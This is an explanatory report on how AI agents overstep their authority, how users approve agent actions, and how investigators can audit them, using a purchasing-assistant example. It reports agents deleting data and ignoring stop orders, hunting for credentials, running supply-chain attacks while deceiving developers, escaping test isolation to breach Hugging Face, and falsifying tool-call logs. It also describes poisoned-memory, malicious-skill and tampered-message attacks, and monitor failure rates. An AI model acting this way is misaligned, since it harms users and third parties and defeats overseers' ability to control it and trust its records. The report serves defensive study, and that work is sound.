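Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents that misbehaved, and several entries involve no attacker. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (unused lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve of.

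Telling an agent to ask before acting doesn't reliably prevent it from acting without permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found more serious behaviour in pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model attacked software outside the scope of a security test. It created fake identities, deceived developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. It completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for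 GPT-5.5.

The whole test was simulated, including the developers and the projects. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model had first received a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of the simulation. The 29.2 percent figure therefore doesn't predict how often Astra would exceed its authority in a purchasing department.

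Unclear instructions only partly explain the behaviour. In an earlier AISI exercise with 122 runs and seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions. The prompt had named systems that were in and out of scope, but OpenAI reports that nobody had told the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this a possible cause. In the Astra tests, AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

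OpenAI describes Astra differently. In the system card, OpenAI says Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports fewer unauthorised transactions and less excessive access in realistic workplace tests. Both accounts may be right, because a model can behave better on ordinary tasks and worse in a difficult security exercise. A company should therefore not treat good average behaviour as a limit on what an agent might do.

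Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The purchasing assistant could make the same mistake if it emailed the employee about the subscription and received an out-of-office message saying "please do whatever is needed until Monday". Approval should therefore come through a separate function that the framework can check, not through text that the model interprets.

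### What users understand about an agent's authority

The most direct test of the assumption about users would be to ask them what their agent can do and compare their answers with its actual permissions. None of the agent studies below reports such a comparison. They measure how well users think they understand agents, how carefully users read requests and what they approve.

An older study of phones, *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012), came closer. It surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3 percent of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Those users could at least see a fixed list of permissions before installation. The purchasing assistant's authority depends on the employee's login, the connected tools and what they can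 do together, and no screen shows her all of that.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0 percent said they fully understood what their agents did, although 62.6 percent doubted whether agents did what they claimed. Of the 107 who answered questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default.

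These are self-reports from volunteers who work with software, so they probably overstate how well the average office worker understands an agent. The answers also show how people can underestimate combined permissions. Of the respondents, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. An agent with read access can disclose a contract if it can also send data, even though reading seems harmless by itself.

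Experience with chatbots doesn't necessarily prepare people for agents. The 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had all used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that could take as many kinds of action as the one in the study.

### What people approve

Yan's experiment is more relevant to an employee in a purchasing department, because its 113 participants did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them.

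Participants used one of three permission systems. Some approved or denied each action. Others reviewed only the actions that a model had not already allowed. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. For some of the unnecessary actions, the table shows how often participants approved them when asked.

| Action outside the task | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
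|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules got the least protection. Their system blocked about 40 percent of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60 percent when people decided on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions. Yet participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

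The two groups' approval rates are not directly comparable, because the group with its own rules saw only the actions that those rules had not already settled. The simulation also put no real money at risk. Some participants may have wanted a lounge pass, so approving it may not have been a mistake. But an employee who approves a similar purchase spends the company's money, and wanting the item doesn't make it part of her task.

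### Approval rates in coding agents

Anthropic has published more data on actual use than any other source here. It reported earlier that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, while permission prompts are mostly about safety.

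In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission prompt during a coding session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful at work, since the testers were in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, but the decline suggests that each additional prompt makes the next one less useful.

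Many users also switch the permission prompts off. Among Claude Code users, 62 percent had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The increase with experience may reflect growing trust, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that some users may just be changing a default they never wanted.

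### "The user approved it"

After an incident, a supplier may argue that the user approved the action. In the dispute over MCP's STDIO interface, Anthropic's defence relied partly on such an approval. The argument works only if:

- the user saw the request;
- she understood it;
- she could foresee its effect;
- she had a real alternative.

A user who has clicked "don't ask again" doesn't see later requests, and she may have allowed much more than she realised. According to Anthropic, 43 percent of active command-line users have rules that allow any command to a programming language such as Python. Since Python can start other programs, such a rule permits nearly everything.

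To judge a request, users have to understand it and compare it with the task they assigned. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved, so most of them probably knew that the lounge pass cost 25 dollars. But the prompt did not include a comparison with the task, so they had to make one themselves to reject the pass.

The effect of an approval is hardest to foresee when it depends on several steps. Suppose the employee allows the assistant to read a rival's contract and, an hour later, to email the paper vendor. She can't tell from either request that the email will contain the rival's price, unless the second one shows the full text and she reads it. An outdated tool description can also mislead her, for example if she approves a draft and the function sends a payment.

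Finally, users need a practical way to refuse. An employee with an invoice due today may have to choose between approving the request and doing the whole job by hand. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that constant clicking "kind of defeats the point of being faster". The researchers suggest letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Otherwise an agent might respond to a refusal by trying to reach the same result another way.

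The argument is convincing when all four conditions hold. Suppose the assistant asks for approval twice a week, each request shows the vendor, the order and the account number from the company's records, and refusing only delays the payment by a day. If the employee approves a payment she knows the company is disputing, it is fair to hold her responsible. But her approval covers only what the request showed her and what she had the authority to agree to.

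### Clearer requests

To make requests easier to judge, OpenAI recommends that companies show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For the subscription, the request could read "This renews a contract for one year. You did not ask for this." Salerno and colleagues also want permission systems to make clear whether the user can reverse an action.

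All of Yan's participants saw plain descriptions, so her experiment can't show how much the descriptions help. They are not sufficient, though, since people who decided on every action still approved 40 percent of the unnecessary ones. The company also has to generate the description from the actual payment parameters, because a description written by the assistant will repeat whatever mistake the assistant has made.

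### Fewer requests

Standing rules can reduce requests, but mostly for people willing to commit to "allow" or "never". In Yan's experiment, rules cut requests from 18 to an average of 10.9. The rules didn't reliably save time over the simulated day when setup time was included.

Another option is to let software make permission decisions for users, and *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how users make these decisions to that end. Such a system could learn users' careless habits along with their real preferences, because a record of approvals doesn't show which ones were careless.

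Anthropic's auto mode uses a model to judge each risky action instead. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, but Anthropic designed the system and ran the comparison. A planted, clearly dangerous command is also easier to recognise than an action that goes slightly beyond a real request. In an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, auto mode missed 17 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

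How the system handles a flagged action also matters. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model flagged all seven unnecessary actions and passed them to the participants, who approved 46 percent. Auto mode often blocks the action and lets the agent look for a safer way to continue, so a tired user can't approve it. For the purchasing assistant, the company could block new contracts completely and ask the employee to review only a few unusual payments.

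### Credentials for one task

A company can also give the agent less authority. OpenAI describes a system in which each request creates a task token tied to the requester and a permitted purpose. The agent exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one kind of action. The purchasing assistant might receive a credential that can pay the paper vendor once, up to 1,840 euros, within ten minutes. It could not use that credential to renew the subscription or edit the vendor records.

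This applies Hardy's remedy to agents and doesn't depend on the employee's attention, but someone other than the model has to set the scope. If the assistant can get any credential by describing what it needs, it can ask for one to renew the subscription. The service that issues credentials therefore has to compare each request with what the employee asked for, which is difficult when she has only said "take care of the invoices".

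Short token lifetimes mainly protect against theft and forgotten access. The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months. An agent can still do a lot of damage in ten minutes if its token grants too much access. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the tokens it already has, so the company must be able to revoke those separately.

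### Enforcement at the affected system

OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A daily payment limit enforced by the bank is one example. Of the four remedies, enforcement at the affected system depends least on anyone's judgement when the payment is made.

The affected system usually receives a request without the reason for it. To the bank, a 380-euro renewal looks like any other bill from the signing service. The accounting server can block the payment if every payment needs an open purchase order and the assistant can't create one. The company then has to raise an order for every legitimate purchase, including small ones that employees now pay for without paperwork. It also has to close old orders promptly, because if last year's order for the subscription were still open, the renewal would look authorised.

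## What investigators need to explain an agent's action

Suppose the company forgot to close last year's order, and the assistant renewed the signing subscription. The accounting server's log shows a payment of 380 euros against an open order, made with valid credentials, just like any other payment. To establish that nobody decided to renew, an investigator needs records from outside the accounting server, and someone must have kept them. This is the situation behind Dutta and Moharir's fifth assumption.

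### Four questions about one action

To explain an agent's action, an investigator has to answer four questions:

- What happened?
- Under whose authority did the agent act?
- Which input led to the action?
- Why did the model choose it?

The affected system's records usually show what happened. To determine whether the agent had the authority to act, investigators need to know the task, the credential and any approval. To find the input, they need the text the model read. The model's choice is the hardest to explain, because nobody can directly read the computation that produced it.

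*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a file deletion to show why a log of actions is not enough to explain what an agent did. Suppose a log shows that an assistant deleted an old vendor list at 14:02 under an employee's login. The log entry would be the same whether the employee asked for the deletion or the assistant followed an instruction hidden in a contract it was summarising.

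The employee's request and the text of the contract would usually be enough to explain the assistant's action. They may not be enough if she asked it to delete "files we no longer need" and a document in the folder described the vendor list as obsolete. Both texts would be in the context, and investigators couldn't tell from the record alone which one led the assistant to delete the list.

The investigator can test whether the document influenced the deletion by running the task again with and without it. If the assistant deletes the list in 18 of 20 runs with the document and in 2 of 20 without it, the document very probably mattered. A single run in each condition would prove little, since a model's choices vary by chance. Every run also needs the same model version, instructions and tool descriptions, and should use a copy of the folder so that a deletion does no harm.

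### Agent-BOM

Li and colleagues propose a record called Agent-BOM, short for agent bill of materials. Despite its name, it is mainly a graph of how an agent came to act. They define it for an agent system S as:

B(S) = (A, V, E, α)

- A is the set of agents.
- V is the set of nodes. Static nodes represent what the agent has available, such as its model, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. Runtime nodes represent a particular task, including its inputs, goal, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results.
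- E is the set of directed edges between nodes. An edge can show that an email entered the context, that a decision selected a tool, or that one agent sent a message to another.
- α attaches security information to nodes and edges, such as a text's source or whether a user confirmed an action.

The graph is meant to answer six questions, shown here for a wrong payment by the purchasing assistant.

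| Audit question | For a wrong payment |
|---|---|
| Where did the risk enter? | Which email, tool result or saved note contained the wrong account? |
| How did it develop during the task? | How did the account number get from that text into the payment? |
| Does it persist? | Did the assistant save the number for later? |
| Did it reach other agents? | Did the assistant pass the number to the contract reviewer? |
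| What triggered the dangerous action? | What in the context and the reasoning led to the payment call? |
| What harm did it do? | How much money left the account? |

None of the six questions is directly about authority. Agent-BOM covers authority through the attached security information, so an auditor can check it only if someone recorded what the user permitted.

An auditor first locates a suspicious node or edge in the graph, such as an unexpected payment call, then traces the graph backward to find the source and forward to find the effects. Finally, the auditor judges the whole path against a rule. For tool misuse, the rule requires dangerous parameters, untrusted text that influenced them, and an effect beyond the user's task.

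Li and colleagues built a plug-in for the personal assistant OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model, and staged four attacks based on published ones.

| Scenario | Attack | What the graph connected |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | The attacker disguised a command to delete the workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved it and ran it in a later session | The outside input, the saved note, the later command and the deleted folder |
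| Malicious skill | A weather skill read private files and sent them out | The skill's hidden code, the call that ran it and the data transfer |
| Tampered message | The attacker changed a task that one agent sent to another, and the change spread to a third | The original goal, the altered message and the changed goals of both agents |
| Rogue agent | An agent told another to send emails without asking the user. The second agent saved this as a preference and later obeyed it | The first agent's instructions, the saved preference and the unconfirmed email |

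The poisoned-memory case is the most useful for a real investigation. A log of the second session would show the agent following a rule it had saved. Investigators could learn that an outsider wrote the rule only by tracing it to the earlier session.

However, the researchers planned each attack, so they knew which path to look for. They report no error rates, and their four cases don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless action. They also compared Agent-BOM with nine other kinds of records, including ordinary logs and software bills of materials. Agent-BOM gets full marks on all six questions, and none of the others gets full marks on more than two. Because the researchers chose the questions and rated the alternatives themselves, the comparison is more useful for understanding what Agent-BOM is meant to do than for judging how well it works.

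Agent-BOM also assumes that nobody has compromised the model service and that nobody can tamper with the collected records. A company that uses a hosted model has to trust that the service is uncompromised, and the actions of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gave a reason to doubt that the records are safe from tampering.

### Tracing a wrong payment

Suppose the paper vendor complains on 20 May that its invoice is unpaid. The bank statement shows that 1,840 euros went to an unfamiliar account on 6 May. The investigator starts from this payment and looks for the earliest record that contains the wrong account number.

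| Earliest record with the wrong number | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| An email in the mailbox | The sender, who may be a forger or may have broken into the vendor's account |
| The text that the connector returned, but not the email itself | The connector |
| The call that the model proposed, but no earlier text | The model, which may have invented the number or mixed up digits |
| The payment, but not the call | The accounting server |

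Here, the account number first appears in an email. The assistant's search had returned two messages from the vendor's address. One was the invoice, which listed the usual account, and the other was a later note announcing a new account, which the assistant paid.

The employee had asked the assistant to pay this month's invoice, and her login permitted the payment. She had authorised a payment to the vendor, but nobody at the company had approved paying a different account. The investigator then traces later events and finds that a second payment, of 610 euros, went to the same account on 13 May without anybody noticing.

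It is less clear why the model followed the note rather than the invoice. Its recorded reasoning includes the statement that the vendor had updated its bank details. The model may have given more weight to the newer message, or it may have followed an instruction in the note to ignore the account on the invoice. Running the task again without that instruction could distinguish between these explanations.

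The company can protect itself without knowing which error occurred, because restricting payments to accounts in the vendor records would prevent both. The model's developer has more need to know, because training a model to resist instructions is different from training it to doubt a plausible change of bank.

### Which records, and who has them

The investigation above depends on records from several parties.

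| Record | Who has it | What the investigator can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request and the developer's instructions | The company, through its framework | Whether the payment was part of the task |
| The model version | The model host | Whether the model had changed, and which version to run again |
| The tool descriptions that the model read | The company, if its framework saved them; the server's operator may have only the latest ones | Whether a description misled the model |
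| The retrieved text | The company's framework has the text as the model received it, and the mail provider has the original | Which message contained the number, and whether the connector altered it |
| The call and its parameters | The framework and the accounting server | Whether the server changed the payment |
| The approval, including what the approver saw | The approval system | Whether anyone agreed, and to what |
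| The credential | The service that issued it and the accounting server | Whose authority the assistant used |
| The effect | The bank and the accounting server | Whether the money moved, and where |

Some of these records also exist in two places, which helps when one copy is wrong. If the framework logged a payment to the vendor's usual account but the accounting server logged a different one, something changed the call between the framework and the server.

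The records need a common identifier as well. If the framework, connector and server each number their events separately, the investigator has to match the records by time and amount. This works for one unusual payment, but not for fifty similar ones in the same minute. The company should agree on identifiers and retention periods with its suppliers before an incident. If a host deletes its records after 30 days, they won't be available to investigate a complaint that arrives after 60.

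### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they communicated through Artifactory, an internal service for software packages, and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

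Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and traced the intrusion to a malicious dataset but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but didn't know that they concerned Hugging Face.

An alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July led its staff to an outside storage account that the agents had used and that contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation.

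OpenAI could have investigated earlier, because it had records of the agents' activity before the attack. After an alert on 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for incident response could have stopped the tests, but OpenAI says they did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

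OpenAI then let outsiders examine its evidence. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that they had slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

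Some basic facts remain unclear. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them to the board, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones at about the same time. The investigators also don't know why many of the agents stopped at once in the early hours of 12 July.

Investigators need to know under whose authority an agent acted. Each agent's task instructions limited it to the specified flaw, and the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope. Many were following assignments from other agents, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, but these assignments did not amount to permission. The agents began with Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, then took more from Hugging Face's systems.

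Investigators need to know which input led to the action. In the OpenAI case, the most likely cause was tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no model at OpenAI had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Comparing many runs this way can partly replace a repeat experiment, but it can't fully separate the effect of impossible tasks from other influences. One other influence may be room to reason, since OpenAI also found that agents with more of it were more likely to join the board.

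Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in its datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

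OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags. The agents' messages and reasoning revealed this mistaken belief, which Hugging Face's 17,000 events could never have done. Their behaviour also supports the explanation, since putting so much effort into faking transcripts makes little sense unless they expected something to read them.

### What a model's stated reasoning can prove

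Investigators can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This text can reveal a plan or a false belief, but it can also leave out what influenced the choice. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their answers without mentioning the pattern.

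The study shows that a convincing explanation isn't sufficient evidence of the real cause, though its models are old and it doesn't show how often current agents omit that cause. An investigator should therefore check an agent's stated reasoning against its actions, its messages and, where possible, repeated runs.

At Hugging Face's scale, even reading the transcripts was difficult. Many ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

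The investigators also could not reproduce the main model's behaviour. An internal research model had powered about 95 percent of the agents, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was sensible because the model had just attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing what the agents would have done with solvable tasks or without a message board.

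The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs people who can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A customer of a hosted model is unlikely to get most of this access, but it can at least ask the host how long each version will stay available, and repeat an important run soon after an incident.

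OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they marked, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some drafting decisions reflected their concern that harsh treatment could discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and for legislation if companies won't grant it.

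### When the agent can alter the log

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which agents falsified the record of a tool call. The agents broke out of their containers, the sealed environments in which they ran, and replaced part of the system that executed their commands. A transcript could then show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

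All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good forgery would be hard to detect from the transcript alone.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published their own.

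A second record outside the agent's control is the best protection against such forgeries. An agent that controls its own container can make its transcript show a harmless command, but it can't easily change what another company's server recorded. For the purchasing assistant, the bank statement is such a record. Investigators can use it to detect a false payment record, but not to recover an email that somebody has removed from the framework's log.

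### Signed records of a process

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a way to preserve an agent's logs and connect them to a result. Both work at JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory. Their design works as follows:

1. A collector records each session, including the prompts, the reasoning, the tool calls and their results. The agent has no access to the stored logs or to the signing key.
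2. When the process ends, the collector calculates a hash of each log and signs a statement that links the hashes to the result, such as a code change or a resolved support case.
3. Before the result takes effect, a separate gate checks the signature, the hashes and the company's policies. If the statement is missing or doesn't match, the gate blocks the result.

In one of their examples, which is close to the purchasing assistant, a support agent reads a customer's complaint and order, applies a refund policy and closes the case without involving a person. For invoices, the signed statement could name the payment instead of the support case, and the accounting server could refuse to pay without the statement.

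The format leaves important details optional. Every statement must include the framework, its version and an accountable owner, but it can omit the model and the tools. The support example can also omit the session log if the log contains another company's secrets. There is a field for a tool's version, but none specifically for the description that the model read. A company that wants to reconstruct payments would have to require these items itself.

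If the host reports which model answered, the format records both that model and the one the company requested. This would help an investigator notice a substitution, but only if the host's report is true.

Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a signed log can still be incomplete or false, as can a model host's signed statement. If an agent falsifies a tool result before it reaches the collector, the collector will sign the false result. They describe the design but report no tests of it in operation.

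### Tracing standards

According to Kainan and Hershman, no widely adopted standard yet covers where agents' outputs come from. Their design reuses in-toto, an established format for signed statements about how people and programs built a piece of software. SLSA also uses this format to describe builds. Neither was designed to record why an agent took an action, such as paying an invoice.

Two newer proposals come closer to recording what investigators need. TRACE, a draft at version 0.2, ties together the model's identity, the policy in force and a hash of the tool calls for one run, but it doesn't link that run to its result. Agent Trace, a draft from January 2026, records who or what wrote each line of code. It could help explain a faulty program but not a wrong payment.

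The company can number each request from the employee without waiting for a standard, and have the framework, the connector and the accounting server include that number in their logs and in the payment reference. An investigator can then trace a line on the bank statement to the right session without guessing, though the number doesn't explain the model's choice.

### Logging duties and privacy

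The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, says otherwise.

These duties did not yet apply in October 2026. Kainan and Hershman write that, under the Act's 2026 amendment, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product rules that cover them. An assistant that only pays invoices probably doesn't qualify as high-risk, although the same software could if the company used it to screen job applicants.

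The Act also sets no format for an agent's session log, so a company could comply and still be unable to trace a wrong payment. Six months of retention can be too short. If an annual audit finds a wrong payment from ten months earlier, the company may no longer have the text that the model read.

Keeping everything for longer puts more sensitive information at risk. A complete log of the purchasing assistant would contain private emails, confidential prices and employees' bank details. Many of the people who wrote those emails never used the assistant and don't know that it read them. The log would also attract thieves, because it brings together information that the company otherwise stores in separate systems.

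Hashes reduce the conflict only partly. Kainan and Hershman point out that a signed statement remains after the company deletes a log for privacy reasons. If someone later produces a copy of the log, its hash shows whether it is genuine. Without a copy, the investigator knows that a session took place but not what the model read. Hashing a short value such as a bank account number doesn't reliably hide it, since anyone can hash likely numbers until one matches.

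The company could instead base the retention period on the possible harm. It could keep the emails behind each payment until the annual audit is finished and, after a few weeks, delete the text of sessions in which the assistant only answered a question. This carries some risk, because an attacker may have planted a note for later in a harmless-looking session. The company should therefore keep the source text of anything the assistant saves to memory for as long as the saved note remains in use.

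## What bills of materials for software, AI systems and agents record

The logs from 6 May show that the purchasing assistant paid the wrong account, but not what else it could have done that day, such as changing the vendor's record. To find that out, an investigator needs a description of the assistant's setup on that date, written before anything went wrong.

A bill of materials can provide this description. In manufacturing, the term means a list of the parts in a product. Three kinds relevant to agents now exist.

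| Kind | Question it answers | Example from the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | What does the software contain? | The framework includes version 2.3 of an email-parsing library |
| SBOM for AI | What did its makers build the AI system from? | The system uses a hosted model, which its developer trained partly on web pages |
| Agent bill of materials | What may the agent do? | The assistant may pay up to 5,000 euros without approval |

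If the company raised the payment limit to 50,000 euros, a single forged invoice could cost it ten times as much, but the SBOM and the SBOM for AI could both stay the same.

### What the software contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* sets out what an SBOM should contain. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the document with 17 partner organisations on 29 July 2026. It replaces a US list of minimum elements from 2021.

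Eight of the 17 fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, signature, date and format. One of these nine records whether the author generated the SBOM before, during or after the build, because the source code can differ from the program a customer installs.

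Companies use SBOMs mainly to find vulnerable software quickly. When researchers report a flaw in an email-parsing library, the company can search its SBOMs for that library instead of asking every supplier. CISA also wants recipients to be able to conclude that they are unaffected if the SBOM doesn't list the library. This requires a complete list, so an SBOM should include indirect dependencies, the components that other components need.

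If an author leaves a field blank, the SBOM should state whether the author doesn't know the answer or is withholding it. The purchasing company can ask the connector's maker for a library version it withheld, but a maker that doesn't know which version it ships probably can't tell whether a new flaw in the library affects the connector.

Every new version of a program should have its own SBOM. This rule is hard to apply to the accounting server, which its operator might update several times a day. CISA acknowledges that so many SBOMs could overwhelm both sides and leaves the details for hosted software to future work.

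The fields have two gaps that matter for agents, and the first is that none of them names the marketplace that delivered the copy. The 2021 list had a field for a component's "supplier", which proved ambiguous when one company makes software and another distributes it. The new list has a field for the producer instead. An SBOM for the tampered Claude Code extension would probably have listed Anthropic, and only a comparison of hashes could have exposed the added code.

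The second gap is that an SBOM may leave out files that contain no code, although it may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. This keeps the list manageable for ordinary software, but an agent's instructions, skills and tool descriptions are largely text, and they affect what it does. In the skills.sh campaign, attackers turned harmless skills into malicious ones by adding instructions. A skill's SBOM could satisfy the minimum elements and still omit the file the attackers changed.

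CISA states that its document creates no new requirements, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. According to *SBOM-Tools auswählen*, a guide from the software company GitLab, this SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the direct dependencies. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and the remaining duties, including the SBOM, apply from December 2027.

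A manufacturer could therefore comply with the EU rule and still leave out the indirect dependencies that CISA asks for. A customer that wants the full list should require it in the contract. The purchasing company only uses the software, so the EU duty falls on the manufacturers that supply it.

### What the makers built the AI system from

CISA argued in 2023 that SBOMs should also cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements for such an SBOM. The list adds 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, to the minimum elements of an ordinary SBOM.

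| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, signature and date of the SBOM |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flow, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Version, producer, hash, training methods, known limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
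| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness tests, uptime |

The list can name several producers for one model, such as the company that trained it and the company that fine-tuned it. This suits the first assumption better than naming a single supplier, because either company could have planted a backdoor. The list also has a field for a hash of the model, which anyone filling it in without access to the weights should mark as unknown. The purchasing company would have to do this for its hosted model.

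Agents appear mainly among the system-level properties. The data flow element describes how information moves between the parts of a system. Its examples include the outside services the system calls, two-way connections to the web, and the protocols agents use to communicate. For the purchasing assistant, it would show that text from vendors' emails reaches the model and that the model's calls reach the accounting server. A reviewer could then see that a stranger's email might influence a payment.

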